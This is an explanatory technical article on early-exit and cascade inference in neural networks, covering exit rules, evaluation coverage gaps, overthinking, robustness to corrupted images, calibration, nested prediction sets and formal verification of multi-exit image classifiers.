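# Early-exit and cascade inference: what evaluations miss when parts of a network are never run

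## How networks skip computation and what a test then leaves unseen

Early exit and cascade inference are two ways of running trained neural networks that use less computation on some inputs than on others. An early-exit network stops at an intermediate layer when the answer available there looks reliable enough. A cascade first runs a model that needs little computation, then runs a model that needs more only on the inputs that the first one passes on. Engineers use both methods to save time, energy and money. These savings are possible because most collections of inputs mix easy cases with hard ones, and a fraction of the network is often enough for the easy ones.

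A network that can skip layers is harder to evaluate than one that runs the same layers on every input. It can reach an answer by several paths, and each test input takes only one of them. The measured accuracy therefore applies only to the paths those inputs took at the settings the testers chose.

### Layers, outputs and confidence

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer transforms a list of numbers using weights learned in training and passes the new list to the next layer. In *Why should we add early exits to neural networks?*, Scardapane, Scarpiniti and colleagues (2020) write a network of n layers as a composition of functions, f(x) = fₙ(… f₂(f₁(x)) …), where x is the input. The output of layer i is its hidden state, hᵢ = fᵢ(hᵢ₋₁). In an image classifier, x holds pixel values and the last layer outputs one score per class. A language model works the same way, except that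 the classes are tokens (words or pieces of words) and the whole chain runs again for every token of the text.

The softmax function turns the scores z into numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1:

p(c) = exp(z(c)) / Σⱼ exp(z(j))

Suppose a classifier gives a picture the scores 2 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for fox. Softmax converts these to 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The answer is "cat", and the usual measure of confidence is the largest of the three numbers, 0.67.

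The confidence score is an output of the network and need not match how often the network is right. Deep networks tend to put too much probability on one class. In *Dynamic Neural Networks*, a survey of the field, Han, Huang and colleagues (2021) warn that an early exit can give a wrong answer with high confidence. This matters because the confidence score determines how much of the network runs in most of these systems.

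### Ways of leaving part of a network unrun

To stop at layer i, a network needs a way to answer from the hidden state hᵢ. Designers therefore attach an internal classifier, a small output layer cᵢ that produces an intermediate answer yᵢ = cᵢ(hᵢ). In 2016 Priyadarshini Panda and colleagues attached simple classifiers to the layers of an already trained image network. *BranchyNet*, presented the same year, trained the exits and the main network together by minimising a weighted sum of the errors at every exit. Its simplest example (Teerapittayanon, McDanel and Kung, 2017) added one exit after the first layer of LeNet, a small network that reads handwritten digits. At the selected threshold, 94.3% of the test images left at that exit, and accuracy was 99.25%, against 99.20% for the original network. Early exit worked less well on harder images, where a deeper network in the same paper ran 44.7%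 of its test images to the end and lost about 1.5 percentage points of accuracy.

Early exit skips every layer after a certain point. Layer skipping omits layers from the middle of the network. A small gate takes the hidden state as input and outputs 1 or 0, and if it outputs 0, the hidden state bypasses the layer unchanged. Some networks apply one block of layers several times instead of using many different layers. Each application is a loop, and running fewer loops reduces the depth without removing any weights from the model.

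Cascades are older than either. Viola and Jones (2001), in *Rapid Object Detection using a Boosted Cascade of Simple Features*, built a face detector that checks every small window of a picture, though nearly all windows contain no face. Their first stage could consist of two brightness comparisons between neighbouring rectangles. With its threshold set to pass every face in a validation set, such a stage still rejected 60% of the other windows. Windows that passed went on to slightly more complex stages, 38 in all, and the detector stopped processing a window as soon as any stage rejected it. The full detector contained more than 6,000 rectangle features, but it evaluated an average of 10 per window on a hard test set of 75 million windows. Viola and Jones trained each stage only on examples that had passed the earlier ones, so the later stages had no training on the windows that the early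 stages discard.

In a cascade of language models, each stage is a whole model. FrugalGPT, a well-known design, queries models in a learned order. As *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026) describes it, a scoring function rates each answer, and the system returns the answer if its score clears the threshold for that step and otherwise queries the next model. A router instead chooses a model based on the request, before any model answers. According to *RLCascadeRouter* (2026), a one-step router can choose among many models but cannot revise its choice after seeing the answer, while an ordinary cascade can reject an answer but cannot freely choose the next model. In a fallback, which is simpler, a second model takes over a request that the first is barred from answering.

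Pruning removes weights or units from a network. Static pruning does this once, for all inputs, and can delete whole layers. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) examines how far a 28-layer decision model can shrink before its decisions change. Deleting six layers changed 0.9% of decisions on familiar items. The best early-exit version of the same model ran 22.8 layers on average and changed 0.7%, so the adaptive method had very little advantage on those items. Dynamic pruning chooses which units to use separately for each input. A layer of 1,000 units might use 200 of them on one photograph and a different 200 on the next.

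Mixture-of-experts models build this sort of choice into the architecture. A layer holds several interchangeable sub-networks E₁, …, Eₘ, the experts, and a router gives each a weight αⱼ that depends on the input. The output is the weighted sum

y = Σⱼ αⱼ Eⱼ(x)

and any expert whose weight is exactly zero need not run. With eight experts and weights of 0.6 and 0.4 on two of them, the other six stay idle for that token. If all the weights are above zero, every expert runs and the layer saves nothing.

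### Exit rules

An exit rule is the test that settles whether to stop. Write pᵢ(c) for the probability that the internal classifier at exit i gives to class c. The commonest rule stops at the first exit where the highest probability reaches a threshold τ:

max over c of pᵢ(c) ≥ τ

The earlier picture's highest probability at exit 1 was 0.67, which is below τ = 0.8, so the network continues to exit 2. Suppose the scores there are 3, 1 and 0. The probabilities become 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, so the network stops and returns "cat".

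BranchyNet uses entropy, which takes account of all the probabilities. Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when the classes share it equally. The network stops when

H(pᵢ) = −Σ pᵢ(c) log pᵢ(c) < T

In the example, the entropy falls from 0.83 at exit 1 to 0.52 at exit 2, so a threshold of 0.6 gives the same result as before. The formula printed in the BranchyNet paper lacks the minus sign and, as printed, would make every input leave at the first exit. *A Survey on Dynamic Neural Networks* (Montello, Güldenring and colleagues, 2025) gives the correct formula. A third quantity, the margin, is the highest probability minus the second highest. In *Two-dimensional early exit optimisation of LLM inference*, Hůla, Adamczyk and colleagues (2026) add up the margins as a model reads a text sentence by sentence, and stop once the total for one class is large enough.

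All of these rules look at confidence scores. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *BERT Loses Patience*, proposed looking at agreement between successive internal classifiers, on the grounds that a single early classifier can be confidently wrong. Their rule keeps a counter:

countᵢ = countᵢ₋₁ + 1 if exits i and i − 1 give the same answer, and 0 otherwise

The network stops when the counter reaches a chosen number t, called the patience. In the cat example, exits 1 and 2 agree, so the network stops at exit 2 with a patience of 1 and continues to the next classifier with a patience of 2. With a patience of 6, the small language model ALBERT ran 1.57 times as fast as normal and scored 85.1 on the development set of a standard collection of language tasks, against 84.4 for the full network. In the same comparison, the entropy and highest-probability rules nearly doubled the speed but lost accuracy.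 Because the internal classifiers read successive states of one network, an error made in an early layer can reach several of them, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it may look.

Every rule includes a number that someone has to choose. *A Survey of Early Exit Deep Neural Networks in NLP* (Bajpai and Hanawal, 2025) describes the usual practice as trying several thresholds on held-out examples, called a calibration set, and keeping the one that does best on accuracy or on a mix of accuracy and speed. Some methods also attach a statistical guarantee to the choice. The direction of a threshold often causes confusion, because more inputs exit early when a threshold on the highest probability is lowered or when one on entropy is raised. The thresholds discussed below are on the highest probability.

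The layers and internal classifiers are fixed once training ends. *T-TAMER* (2025) notes that the exit rule is the only part an operator can control at inference time. One trained network is therefore many systems, one for each setting of the rule, and switching between them can be as easy as editing a line in a configuration file.

### What a test leaves unseen

People usually test a classifier by running it on labelled inputs and counting the correct answers. If the system skips some of its computation, this test doesn't measure the answers that other paths would have given, the system's behaviour at other settings, or any parts that no test input reached.

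Once an input leaves at an early exit, the later layers never process it, so the original model's prediction "is never revealed", as Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) write in *Apparate*. An operator can see that 80% of requests left early but has no running count of how many the full network would have answered differently. The same gap appears in *FlexUMM* (2026), a method for models that both interpret and generate images. An audit of 750 inputs found 10 that left before the last layer. It recorded the exit signals at every candidate depth up to the point of exit, so the traces contain nothing from the final layer, depth 28, for those 10. The test software also did not keep a common record of which answers were right, and the paper makes no claim about accuracy at the early exit.

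How much is missing depends on the design. In BranchyNet's procedure, every input passes through exit 1, which computes an answer before the exit rule is applied. That answer can be recorded even for inputs that continue, but deeper exits compute no answers for inputs that have already left. Similarly, the cheap model in a language-model cascade answers every request the cascade receives, while later models answer only the requests passed on to them. A one-step router sends each request to a single model, so every model's answers are missing for the requests sent elsewhere.

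The direct remedy is a forced run, in which the tester overrides the exit rule so that a chosen path runs on every input. Dai and colleagues built a system that does this permanently. It returns the early answer as soon as it is ready, but lets every input continue to the last layer and compares the two answers. Users get faster responses and the operator gets a constant check on accuracy, but the system saves no computation. For an operator who adopted early exit to cut hardware costs, this is practical only in a test or on a small sample of traffic.

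A test at one threshold, depth or level of pruning covers only that configuration, and the one in use may be different. A statically pruned network runs the same computation on every input, but it can still answer differently from the original network that was tested. With early exit, a test result can become outdated more gradually. Dai and colleagues set thresholds once, at the start of a stream of requests, and measured average accuracy over the stream at 84.5% for image tasks and 86.8% for text. When they retuned the thresholds whenever recent accuracy fell below 99%, the averages were 98.6% and 98.3%. Part of that gain came from letting fewer inputs exit early, since the median saving in response time fell from about 74% to 44% on images and 27% on text. Still, an operator could not have learned from the exit records alone that the original thresholds no longer worked well.

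In that experiment, the inputs changed while the thresholds stayed fixed. A distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a network receives in use and those used to train or test it. It can change how often each internal classifier is right, as it would for any classifier. In an early-exit network, it can also change which exit each input takes, because the confidence scores change too.

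A threshold may behave differently in service than it did in the test, even with similar inputs. *Batched Early-Exit LLM Inference Done Right with DREX* (2025) set thresholds for a language model from a sweep that recorded, at several depths, whether the intermediate answer matched the full model's. Some thresholds were meant to produce a target rate of early exits, and if a live run missed that rate by more than five percentage points, the experimenters reset the threshold from the scores logged in that run. The exit rate also varied between repeats of the same run. Rounding errors depended on which requests the hardware was processing together, and they could move scores close to the threshold to either side of it, so two runs with the same weights, prompts and threshold can take different paths through the network.

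Coverage is the share of a system's parts or paths that a test set has run, and it can be low without any sign of it in the accuracy figure. One version of the model in *Sirius-Tiamat* had a single exit, at layer 20 of 28. On familiar items it ran 23.0 layers on average, so about five in every eight items left early. On two other groups, unseen items and items from public sources, the average was 28.0 layers. The exit was effectively out of use there, and the reported rate of changed decisions was 0.0% because the full model was being compared with itself. Someone who read only that column might conclude that the exit is harmless on new material. After recalibrating the confidence scores, the experimenters chose a new threshold, and the averages fell to 21.3 and 26.3 layers. They again found that 0.0% of decisions changed, but this result was evidence about the exit because some items had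 now used it.

*FlexUMM* shows how much coverage depends on the choice of test. In the audit of 750 inputs, all 10 early exits came at depth 26, and none came at depth 22 or 24. Another router, trained by the same method but with a somewhat different set of permitted depths, exited at depth 22 on 296 of the 2,374 questions in another benchmark. A tester who used only the 750 audit inputs would have had no data on an exit that a similar system used for about an eighth of its questions.

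Running a part only a few times is also a weak test of it. If an exit handled 10 inputs and got all 10 right, its true error rate could still be as high as one in four (the chance of 10 right answers in a row would then be about 5%). Rarely used exits may become more common in language models. In *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, Wei, Du and colleagues (2026) measured how many layers various models could skip without losing more than about five points of accuracy, if an ideal rule with knowledge of the final layer chose the exits. On a test of general knowledge, the figure was 4.7% of layers for Llama 2 (2023) and 0.2% for its successor, Llama 3. The trend has exceptions, such as an open model from OpenAI that reached 7.3%. But where so little can be skipped safely, few inputs in an ordinary test set will take the early exits, so the estimate of accuracy there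 will be rough.

### Deployed accuracy as a sum over exits

A short formula shows what an accuracy figure for such a system contains. Each input leaves at exactly one exit, counting the end of the full path as the last exit. The accuracy in use is therefore

accuracy = Σₖ P(exit k) × P(correct at k | exit k)

The first factor is the share of inputs that leave at exit k, and the second is the accuracy of exit k on those inputs alone. An ordinary test estimates both. The formula omits P(correct at k | another exit taken), the accuracy exit k would have on inputs that left elsewhere. If the inputs to a four-exit system are grouped by the exit they took, there are sixteen accuracies, one for each exit on each group. The test estimates only the four for exits on their own groups.

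Those missing entries do no harm as long as the exit rule and the inputs stay the same, but they matter once the threshold changes. Suppose a network with one early exit is tested on 1,000 inputs. It answers 800 of them at exit 1 and gets 760 right. The other 200 take the full path, and it gets 140 of those right. The accuracy is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.90.

The operator now lowers the threshold to save more computation, and 100 of those 200 inputs leave at exit 1 instead. The full path had answered 75 of these 100 correctly. Suppose nobody has run exit 1 on them, or the log kept only the answers the system returned.

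| Inputs | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| 800 that leave at exit 1 both times | 760 | 760 |
| 100 that move to exit 1 | 75 | unknown, 0 to 100 |
| 100 that take the full path both times | 65 | 65 |
| All 1,000 | 900 | 825 to 925 |

The new accuracy lies between 82.5% and 92.5%. The range is ten percentage points wide because 10% of inputs changed path, and repeating the original test with more inputs would not narrow it.

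The 95% accuracy already measured at exit 1 may not hold for the 100 inputs that moved there. It comes from the 800 inputs on which exit 1 was most confident, and by construction exit 1 was less confident on the 100 that moved. If the 95% did hold, overall accuracy would be 92.0%, and the setting that uses less computation would also appear more accurate. If exit 1 gets 60 of the 100 right, overall accuracy is 88.5%. It needs to get 75 right to match the other setting's accuracy. Statistical methods can estimate the number from logs under further assumptions, but in this design, forcing the 100 inputs through exit 1 takes little computation and gives the exact number for this test set.

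The effect of raising the threshold is harder to check. Suppose a stricter setting sends 100 of the original 800 inputs on to the full path, and exit 1 had got 85 of them right. The new accuracy lies between 81.5% and 91.5%, and even a complete log can't narrow this range, because the later layers never ran on those inputs. It is also unsafe to assume that more computation can only improve the answers. Zhou and colleagues plotted error against depth for ALBERT on a paraphrase recognition task, and found that the error rate rose after the tenth layer even as the network's confidence kept increasing. Researchers call it overthinking when a network has the right answer at an early exit and loses it in later layers.

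When a model writes text, each token becomes part of the input for the next, so a different exit at one token can change everything that follows. In the DREX experiments, rounding changed some exits, and this was enough to make the continuations diverge. A stored answer from exit 1 for the fortieth token therefore belongs to a text that the model might never have written at the new threshold. To see how the model would behave at that threshold, the evaluator has to generate the text again.

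## Image classifiers with early exits

Image classifiers are the simplest systems for studying early exits because each input gets a single answer and a tester can run every exit on a whole test set with little compute. Most of the experiments below use CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which each contain 60,000 tiny photographs, sorted into 10 and 100 classes respectively, or Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes and somewhat larger pictures.

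### Training the exits

Teerapittayanon and colleagues trained BranchyNet's exits together with its main network, and found that giving more weight to the early exits' errors also made the later exits more accurate. They added two early exits to AlexNet, an eight-layer image network. On CIFAR-10, 65.6% of test images left at the first exit and 25.2% at the second, and accuracy was 79.19%, compared with 78.38% for the original AlexNet. Joint training changes the layers that the exits share, so a test of the original AlexNet is weak evidence about the new network, even for images that go all the way to the final exit.

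Kaya, Hong and Dumitras (2018), in *Shallow-Deep Networks*, wanted to see how an answer develops inside an ordinary network. They attached six internal classifiers at the layers closest to 15%, 30%, 45%, 60%, 75% and 90% of the full computation. Each classifier shrinks the hidden state by pooling, then uses a single layer to turn the result into class scores.

The internal classifiers were trained in two ways. The first freezes the main network and adjusts only the internal classifiers. This leaves the last layer's answers unchanged, so anyone can add exits to a trained network and see what it would have answered at each depth. The second trains everything jointly from scratch, with a weight on each exit that starts at 0.01 and rises to that exit's share of the computation. On Tiny ImageNet, a standard VGG-16 network classified 58.6% of test images correctly. Its best internal classifier,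 at exit 6, reached 59.3% with the main network frozen and 63.1% with joint training. *How to Train Your Multi-Exit Model?* (2024) also describes a mixed schedule, in which the main network trains alone before everything trains together.

### Overthinking

If an internal classifier is more accurate than the last layer, it must be right on some images that the last layer gets wrong. Kaya and colleagues counted these images using the frozen VGG-16. Out of every 100 Tiny ImageNet test images, the last layer got 59 right. At least one internal classifier was right on 71, and the last layer was also right on 55 of these and wrong on the other 16. Only the last layer was right on another 4, and no classifier was right on the remaining 25.

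Kaya and colleagues use "overthinking" in a wider sense, for any input that an internal classifier already gets right. The effect is wasteful if the later layers only repeat the answer, and destructive if the last layer replaces it with a wrong one. They report the following figures:

| Data set | Images that some internal classifier gets right | Computation saved by stopping at the first right answer | Accuracy lost to the destructive effect |
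|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95% | 73% | 4 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 81% | 55% | 13 points |
| Tiny ImageNet | 69% | 40% | 14 points |

In the worst case, about half of the images that a network misclassified were ones it had classified correctly at an earlier depth. An ordinary test of the last layer does not show this.

These figures are upper limits, because they assume that someone who knows the correct label chooses the exit. Seven answers are also more likely than one to include a correct answer by chance. A real exit rule has only the confidence score, and with the best threshold the frozen VGG-16 reached 60.4%, a gain of about 2 points out of the 16 available. Much of the shortfall comes from low confidence in correct early answers that the last layer would get wrong. Their confidence averaged about 0.3, compared with 0.6 for other correct answers, so the exit rule tends to keep running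 the network on images where it should stop.

A malicious trainer can build a backdoor into a network, so that it behaves normally until a secret trigger appears in the picture. Kaya and colleagues took a VGG-16 with a backdoor that made it label 98% of images as "dog" when they had a small white square in the corner. They froze the network and attached exits. On images with the square, accuracy was 87% at exit 4, 76% at exit 5, 38% at exit 6 and 12% at the last layer. With early exits switched on at a threshold of 0.8, accuracy on these images was 84%.

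Kaya and colleagues present this as a possible defence, and it worked fairly well against this attack. But the fault was mostly in the last few layers, so a test with early exits on would have greatly understated it, and an operator who later switched the exits off would have restored the full attack. An attacker could also plant a fault in the early layers instead.

Disagreement between exits can also help to detect errors. Kaya and colleagues define a confusion score, which adds up how far the last layer's probabilities are from those at each internal exit:

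D(x) = Σᵢ Σ_c |p_last(c) − pᵢ(c)|

Of the images that VGG-16 got wrong, 24% had a higher confidence than the average correct answer, so a check on confidence would tend to miss them. Only 5.5% had a lower confusion score than the average correct answer. But computing the score requires the last layer's output, so an operator can't use it to monitor inputs that exit early.

### Exits that meet only some of the inputs

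In both designs, every exit learns from every training image. In use, exit 3 receives only the images that exits 1 and 2 passed on, which are mostly the harder ones. Addad, Lechervy and Jurie call this a train-test mismatch in *Balancing Accuracy and Efficiency in Budget-Aware Early-Exiting Neural Networks*. Exit 3 trains partly on easy images that it will rarely receive, and exit 1 trains partly on hard images that it will usually pass on.

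Their remedy is to estimate during training where each image would leave. A small network looks at the confidence scores at exit k and estimates the probability qₖ(x) that image x would stop there if it arrived. The probability of leaving at exit k is then

P(exit k | x) = qₖ(x) × (1 − q₁(x)) × … × (1 − qₖ₋₁(x))

and the last exit takes whatever remains. If q₁ is 0.6 and q₂ is 0.5 in a three-exit network, the image has probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 of leaving at the three exits. Training weights the image's error at each exit by this probability plus 1. Addad and colleagues added the 1 because the network otherwise tended to favour a single exit. *Learning to Weight Samples for Dynamic Early-exiting Networks* (2022) took a similar approach earlier, with a second network that learns how much each image should count at each exit.

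Specialised training of this kind can make an exit more accurate in use, but it may leave the exit weaker on images it was not expected to handle. Changing the threshold later would send some of those images to that exit.

### Corrupted images

The inputs can also change. In *Understanding the Robustness of Multi-Exit Models under Common Corruptions*, Mehra, Seto and colleagues (2022) trained VGG-16 and ResNet-56, each with six internal classifiers, on clean CIFAR images. They then tested both networks on clean images and on copies with one of fifteen kinds of damage, including noise, blur, snow, fog and heavy compression.

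They compared three exit rules. One uses a confidence threshold, and another uses patience, the number of consecutive exits that agree. The third finds the training images most similar to the input and stops if the exit gives enough of them the same answer. They compared these rules with an oracle, which is given the correct label and stops at the first exit that predicts it.

On clean CIFAR-10 images, an ordinary ResNet-56 was right 91.2% of the time and the oracle 96.3%. On damaged images the figures were 66.7% and 80.1%, and the oracle used only 44% of the full computation. So the right answer was often available somewhere in the network, but the practical rules rarely found it and improved on the last layer by only about 1 percentage point. Averaged over the experiments, the gap between the oracle and the practical rules was about 5 percentage points wider on damaged images than on clean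 ones.

Mehra and colleagues divide the missed answers into two groups, considering only images that at least one exit classifies correctly. For each such image x, e*(x) is the first correct exit and e(x) is the exit the rule chooses.

- Underthinking: e(x) comes before e*(x), so the network stops too soon and the answer is wrong.
- Overthinking: e(x) comes after e*(x) and the answer there is wrong. This extends the destructive effect to answers lost at any exit, where Kaya and colleagues looked only at the last layer.

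It follows from these definitions that the two groups account for the whole gap:

oracle accuracy − accuracy in use = (underthinking images + overthinking images) / all images

Both groups were larger on damaged images under all three rules. Raising the threshold reduced underthinking but increased overthinking by a similar amount, so the gap stayed about the same. Operators therefore can't count on a higher threshold to restore lost accuracy.

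Mehra and colleagues trace the problem mainly to calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy. On damaged images, calibration was worse at every exit and the exits disagreed more often, with later exits misclassifying images that earlier ones had classified correctly. Training with AugMix, a method that artificially alters images, improved calibration and consistency and narrowed the gap, though not to its size on clean images. Another remedy, which adjusts some of the network's internal averages to the new images, raised accuracy by about 10 points but barely changed underthinking or overthinking, so a large gain in accuracy doesn't necessarily mean better exit decisions.

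Damage can also send more images to the later layers. *SAFE-KD* (2026), a training method for image networks with exits, has this effect because it lowers the network's confidence on damaged images. This helps because the deeper layers are more accurate on those images, with a mean error on damaged CIFAR-10 images of 20.9 at the last layer, compared with 30.2 at exit 1. The outcome seems to depend on whether confidence falls along with accuracy. If confidence stays high while accuracy falls, the network returns more wrong answers at early exits instead of using more computation to avoid some of them.

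In *Safety-Aware Cascaded Inference for Crop Damage Assessment with Controlled Error Trade-offs* (2026), a first model screens each photograph and sends uncertain cases to an expert model. Of 3,571 test images, the expert received 85.6% when they were clean and 96.8% when they had simulated sensor noise, which removed nearly all of the saving. The experimenters added noise only to the first model's copy of each image and gave the expert the clean version, so, as the paper explains, the expert's answers did not change. The test therefore did not measure how the expert would handle a noisy photograph, which an operator needs to know if both models share one camera.

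Retuning the threshold while the system runs, as Dai and colleagues did, can also help with damaged images. *Beyond Greedy Exits* (2025) does this for a model that writes image captions, and it lost less quality on noisy images than methods with fixed thresholds. But the thresholds in use keep moving away from those anyone has tested.

### Prediction sets that contradict each other

Some classifiers return a set of labels instead of one. This prediction set should contain the correct label with a chosen probability, such as 95%, and a larger set means more uncertainty. In a network with early exits, each exit can produce its own set, and one would expect later exits only to remove labels.

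Jazbec, Forré and colleagues (2023), in *Early-Exit Neural Networks with Nested Prediction Sets*, found that standard methods do not behave this way. Suppose exit 1 returns {cat, dog}, exit 2 returns {cat} and exit 3 returns {cat, fox}. Exit 1 has ruled out "fox", yet it comes back at exit 3. To measure this, they divide the number of labels that every set so far has contained by the size of the current set:

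N(t) = |C₁ ∩ … ∩ Cₜ| / |Cₜ|

In the example, only "cat" is in all three sets and the last set has two labels, so N(3) = 1/2. A network that never brings back a dropped label scores 1 at every exit. Jazbec and colleagues tested a network designed for early exits on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. It scored below 1 with each of two standard ways of building the sets.

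Disagreement between exits matters when a system acts on an early answer. A driving system might stop checking for pedestrians because exit 1 ruled them out, although exit 3 would have restored them as a possibility. If the network stops at exit 1, nobody sees the contradiction because exit 3 never runs.

Keeping only the labels that appear in every set removes the contradictions, but the correct label then drops out more often. With five exits at 95% each, the chance that at least one exit drops it could be as high as 25%. Jazbec and colleagues instead borrow a statistical method for data that arrive over time. At each exit, they divide the exit's average prediction for a label by its prediction under one random draw of its output weights, then multiply this ratio by those from earlier exits. A label stays as long as the product is at most 1/α, which is 20 for a 95% target.

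The method produced sets that never contradicted each other and still usually contained the correct label, but they were up to about twice as large. Its guarantee holds exactly only if the random draws already take account of the test image and its correct label. That label is unknown when the model is in use, so the practical version relies on the training data alone. This approximation is good when one more example would hardly change the model, but poor for unfamiliar inputs. For those inputs, the sets should become empty to signal that something is wrong, but before that happens they can be small and look like confident answers.

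### Calibration and failure prediction

Improving calibration seems a sensible response to the corruption results. A classifier is calibrated if it is right on 70% of the inputs to which it gives a confidence of 0.7, and likewise for every other confidence value. Researchers usually measure miscalibration with expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, and reduce it with temperature scaling, which divides the class scores by a constant before softmax.

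In *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks*, Kubaty, Szatkowski and colleagues (2025) argue that calibration is the wrong target for exit decisions. An exit that gives every image a confidence of 0.7 and is right on 70% of them is perfectly calibrated, but a threshold can only stop all the images or none. Calibration also describes one exit at a time, so it doesn't show whether the next exit would do better. Kubaty and colleagues prove that calibrated exits improve on average with depth if each exit sorts the inputs into finer groups than the one before it, but calibration alone does not ensure this.

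When no exit can classify an image correctly, a calibrated network has low confidence at every exit, so it runs every layer and still returns a wrong answer. Stopping at exit 1 would save computation without reducing accuracy.

Temperature scaling can also change how inputs rank by confidence. In a small example with four classes, images A, B and C have confidences of 0.45, 0.40 and 0.38. At a temperature of 0.3 these become 0.59, 0.77 and 0.58, so B overtakes A. At a temperature of 3 they become 0.328, 0.296 and 0.299, and B falls to last place. The new order depends on how each image's remaining probability is spread over the other classes. Because a threshold selects the most confident inputs to exit early, temperature scaling can change which images exit, even though it is meant only to correct the confidence values.

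Kubaty and colleagues therefore define the ideal decision directly. For exit m, with answer yₘ and correct label y,

stop = 1 if yₘ = y, or if neither exit m nor any later exit gives y

and stop = 0 otherwise. Their early-exit failure prediction score measures how well an exit's confidence separates the two cases. It is the probability that a randomly chosen image that should stop has a higher confidence than one that should continue. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. To compute it, a tester needs labelled images and a forced run.

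They also trained a small network at each exit to predict the stop decision from the five highest class probabilities at that exit and the corresponding values from earlier exits. Its output replaces the confidence score in the exit rule and adds about 0.001% to the computation. The table gives results for MSDNet, a network designed for early exits, on CIFAR-100 with about a quarter of the full computation:

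| Version | Accuracy | Calibration error (lower is better) | Failure prediction score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 71.38% | 0.21 | 0.82 |
| Temperature scaling | 71.92% | 0.02 | 0.83 |
| Trained to predict the stop decision | 73.27% | 0.15 | 0.86 |

The best-calibrated version was not the most accurate. Kubaty and colleagues also improved a calibrated MSDNet's balance of accuracy and computation by deliberately making it overconfident. To check that the gain from predicting the stop decision did not come only from adding a small network, they trained the same network to predict only whether the current answer was right. On Tiny ImageNet, with a quarter of the computation, this version reached 49.1% accuracy, compared with 50.7% for the version that predicts the stop decision.

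The gains are modest and shrink as the computation allowed increases. With three quarters of the computation, the three MSDNet versions were within about 0.1 points of each other. The score can also miss small differences in accuracy. On one ImageNet network, temperature scaling and the new method both scored 0.76, although the new method was slightly more accurate. A high value of the new output may indicate a right answer or an image that more computation is unlikely to help, so it can't be read as the chance that the answer is right.

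Calibration can also fail to carry over to new inputs. Kubaty and colleagues trained a network on photographs and tested it on five other kinds of picture with the same classes. Temperature scaling, fitted on photographs, cut the calibration error on photographs from 0.21 to 0.02, but raised it from 0.04 to 0.18 on clip art and from 0.04 to 0.23 on sketches. Kubaty and colleagues write that scaling reduced the error on unfamiliar kinds of picture, but their table shows an increase on all five.

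### Formal verification as an audit

All the methods so far test a network on particular images. Formal verification instead tries to prove a statement about every input in a region, including untested ones. A program called a solver takes the network, the region and a description of the failure. It returns SAFE if no input in the region can cause the failure, or UNSAFE with an input that causes it. It returns UNKNOWN if it runs out of time or its estimates are too loose.

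A common statement to prove is local robustness: small changes to an image x do not change the answer. The region is the set of all images x′ within a distance ε of x. In an ordinary network, the failure is that some class overtakes the original answer w at the last layer. With early exits the answer can come from several places, so Elboher, Raviv and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Efficiency and Safety*, had to redefine the failure. Write pₑ(c; x′) for the probability of class c at exit e, and τₑ for the threshold there. The network fails if there is an image x′ in the region, a class c other than w and an exit e such that

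- pₑ(c; x′) > τₑ if e is an early exit, or class c beats w if e is the last layer, and
- pⱼ(w; x′) < τⱼ at every exit j before e.

The condition on earlier exits excludes false alarms. If the network has already stopped at exit 1 with answer w, it does not matter that another class would have won at exit 2. The condition omits other wrong classes at earlier exits because any that reached the threshold would already be a failure there. All thresholds are above 0.5, so two classes can't both reach the threshold at the same exit.

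A basic algorithm goes through the exits in order and asks the solver about each rival class in turn. It can stop as soon as it finds a failure, but to return SAFE it must rule out every class at every exit. With 100 classes, that means 99 questions per exit. The improved algorithm tries to avoid most of them. At each early exit it proceeds as follows:

1. It asks whether any image in the region gives w a probability below the threshold τ. If none does, every image that reaches this exit stops here with answer w. Earlier rounds have already ruled out wrong answers at the previous exits, so the algorithm returns SAFE and ignores all later layers.
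2. If some image does fall below τ, it asks whether any gives w a probability below 1 − τ. If none does, no rival can exceed τ, because the probabilities add up to 1. With τ = 0.9, for example, a rival can pass only if w falls below 0.1. The algorithm then moves on to the next exit.
3. If w can fall below 1 − τ, it checks the rival classes one by one, as the basic algorithm does. It returns UNSAFE if it finds a failure, and otherwise moves on.

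At the last layer, the algorithm tests whether any rival can beat w and, if necessary, checks the rivals individually. The paper's main listing states the 1 − τ condition with "for all" images, while the appendix uses "there exists". Only the appendix version is valid, because a single image below 1 − τ makes the individual checks necessary.

The time saved depends on whether nearby images take the same path. If every image in the region leaves at exit 1, the solver doesn't analyse the later layers. Skipping them matters because the solver's worst-case running time grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Elboher and colleagues found that a proof often ended at the same exit the original image took. The solver proved 39 images SAFE that had left a ResNet-18 at exit 1, and 37 of those proofs also ended at exit 1.

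They tested four networks with an existing solver, Alpha-Beta CROWN, and a limit of 30 minutes per example. One network reads handwritten digits from a collection called MNIST, and the others classify CIFAR-10 images. The table gives the average time in seconds to reach each result, first with the basic algorithm and then with the improved one:

| Network | Parameters | SAFE | UNSAFE |
|---|---|---|---|
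| Six-layer network, MNIST | 1.5 million | 13.0 → 1.1 | 0.5 → 0.6 |
| LeNet-5 | 0.6 million | 56.9 → 7.3 | 2.3 → 2.3 |
| ResNet-18 | 11.2 million | 409.4 → 42.6 | 3.5 → 5.7 |
| VGG-16 | 33.8 million | no proofs → 1,532.4 | 5.4 → 8.8 |

The improved algorithm made proofs of safety roughly eight to eleven times faster on the three smaller networks and made them possible on VGG-16. Finding failures took slightly longer on most networks. The number of unresolved cases changed little. UNKNOWN results fell from 672 to 652 on the digit network and rose from 159 to 162 on ResNet-18.

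Elboher and colleagues also suggest adding exits to ordinary networks to make them easier to verify. On CIFAR-100, they tested 25 images with a ResNet-18 at ε = 0.001. With exits, the solver proved 14 of them SAFE in about an hour each. Without exits, it proved none within two hours. However, these proofs apply only to the network with exits. A proof that ends at exit 1 does not cover the later layers, so it gives no assurance about the full path. An operator who raises the threshold or switches early exit off needs a new proof.

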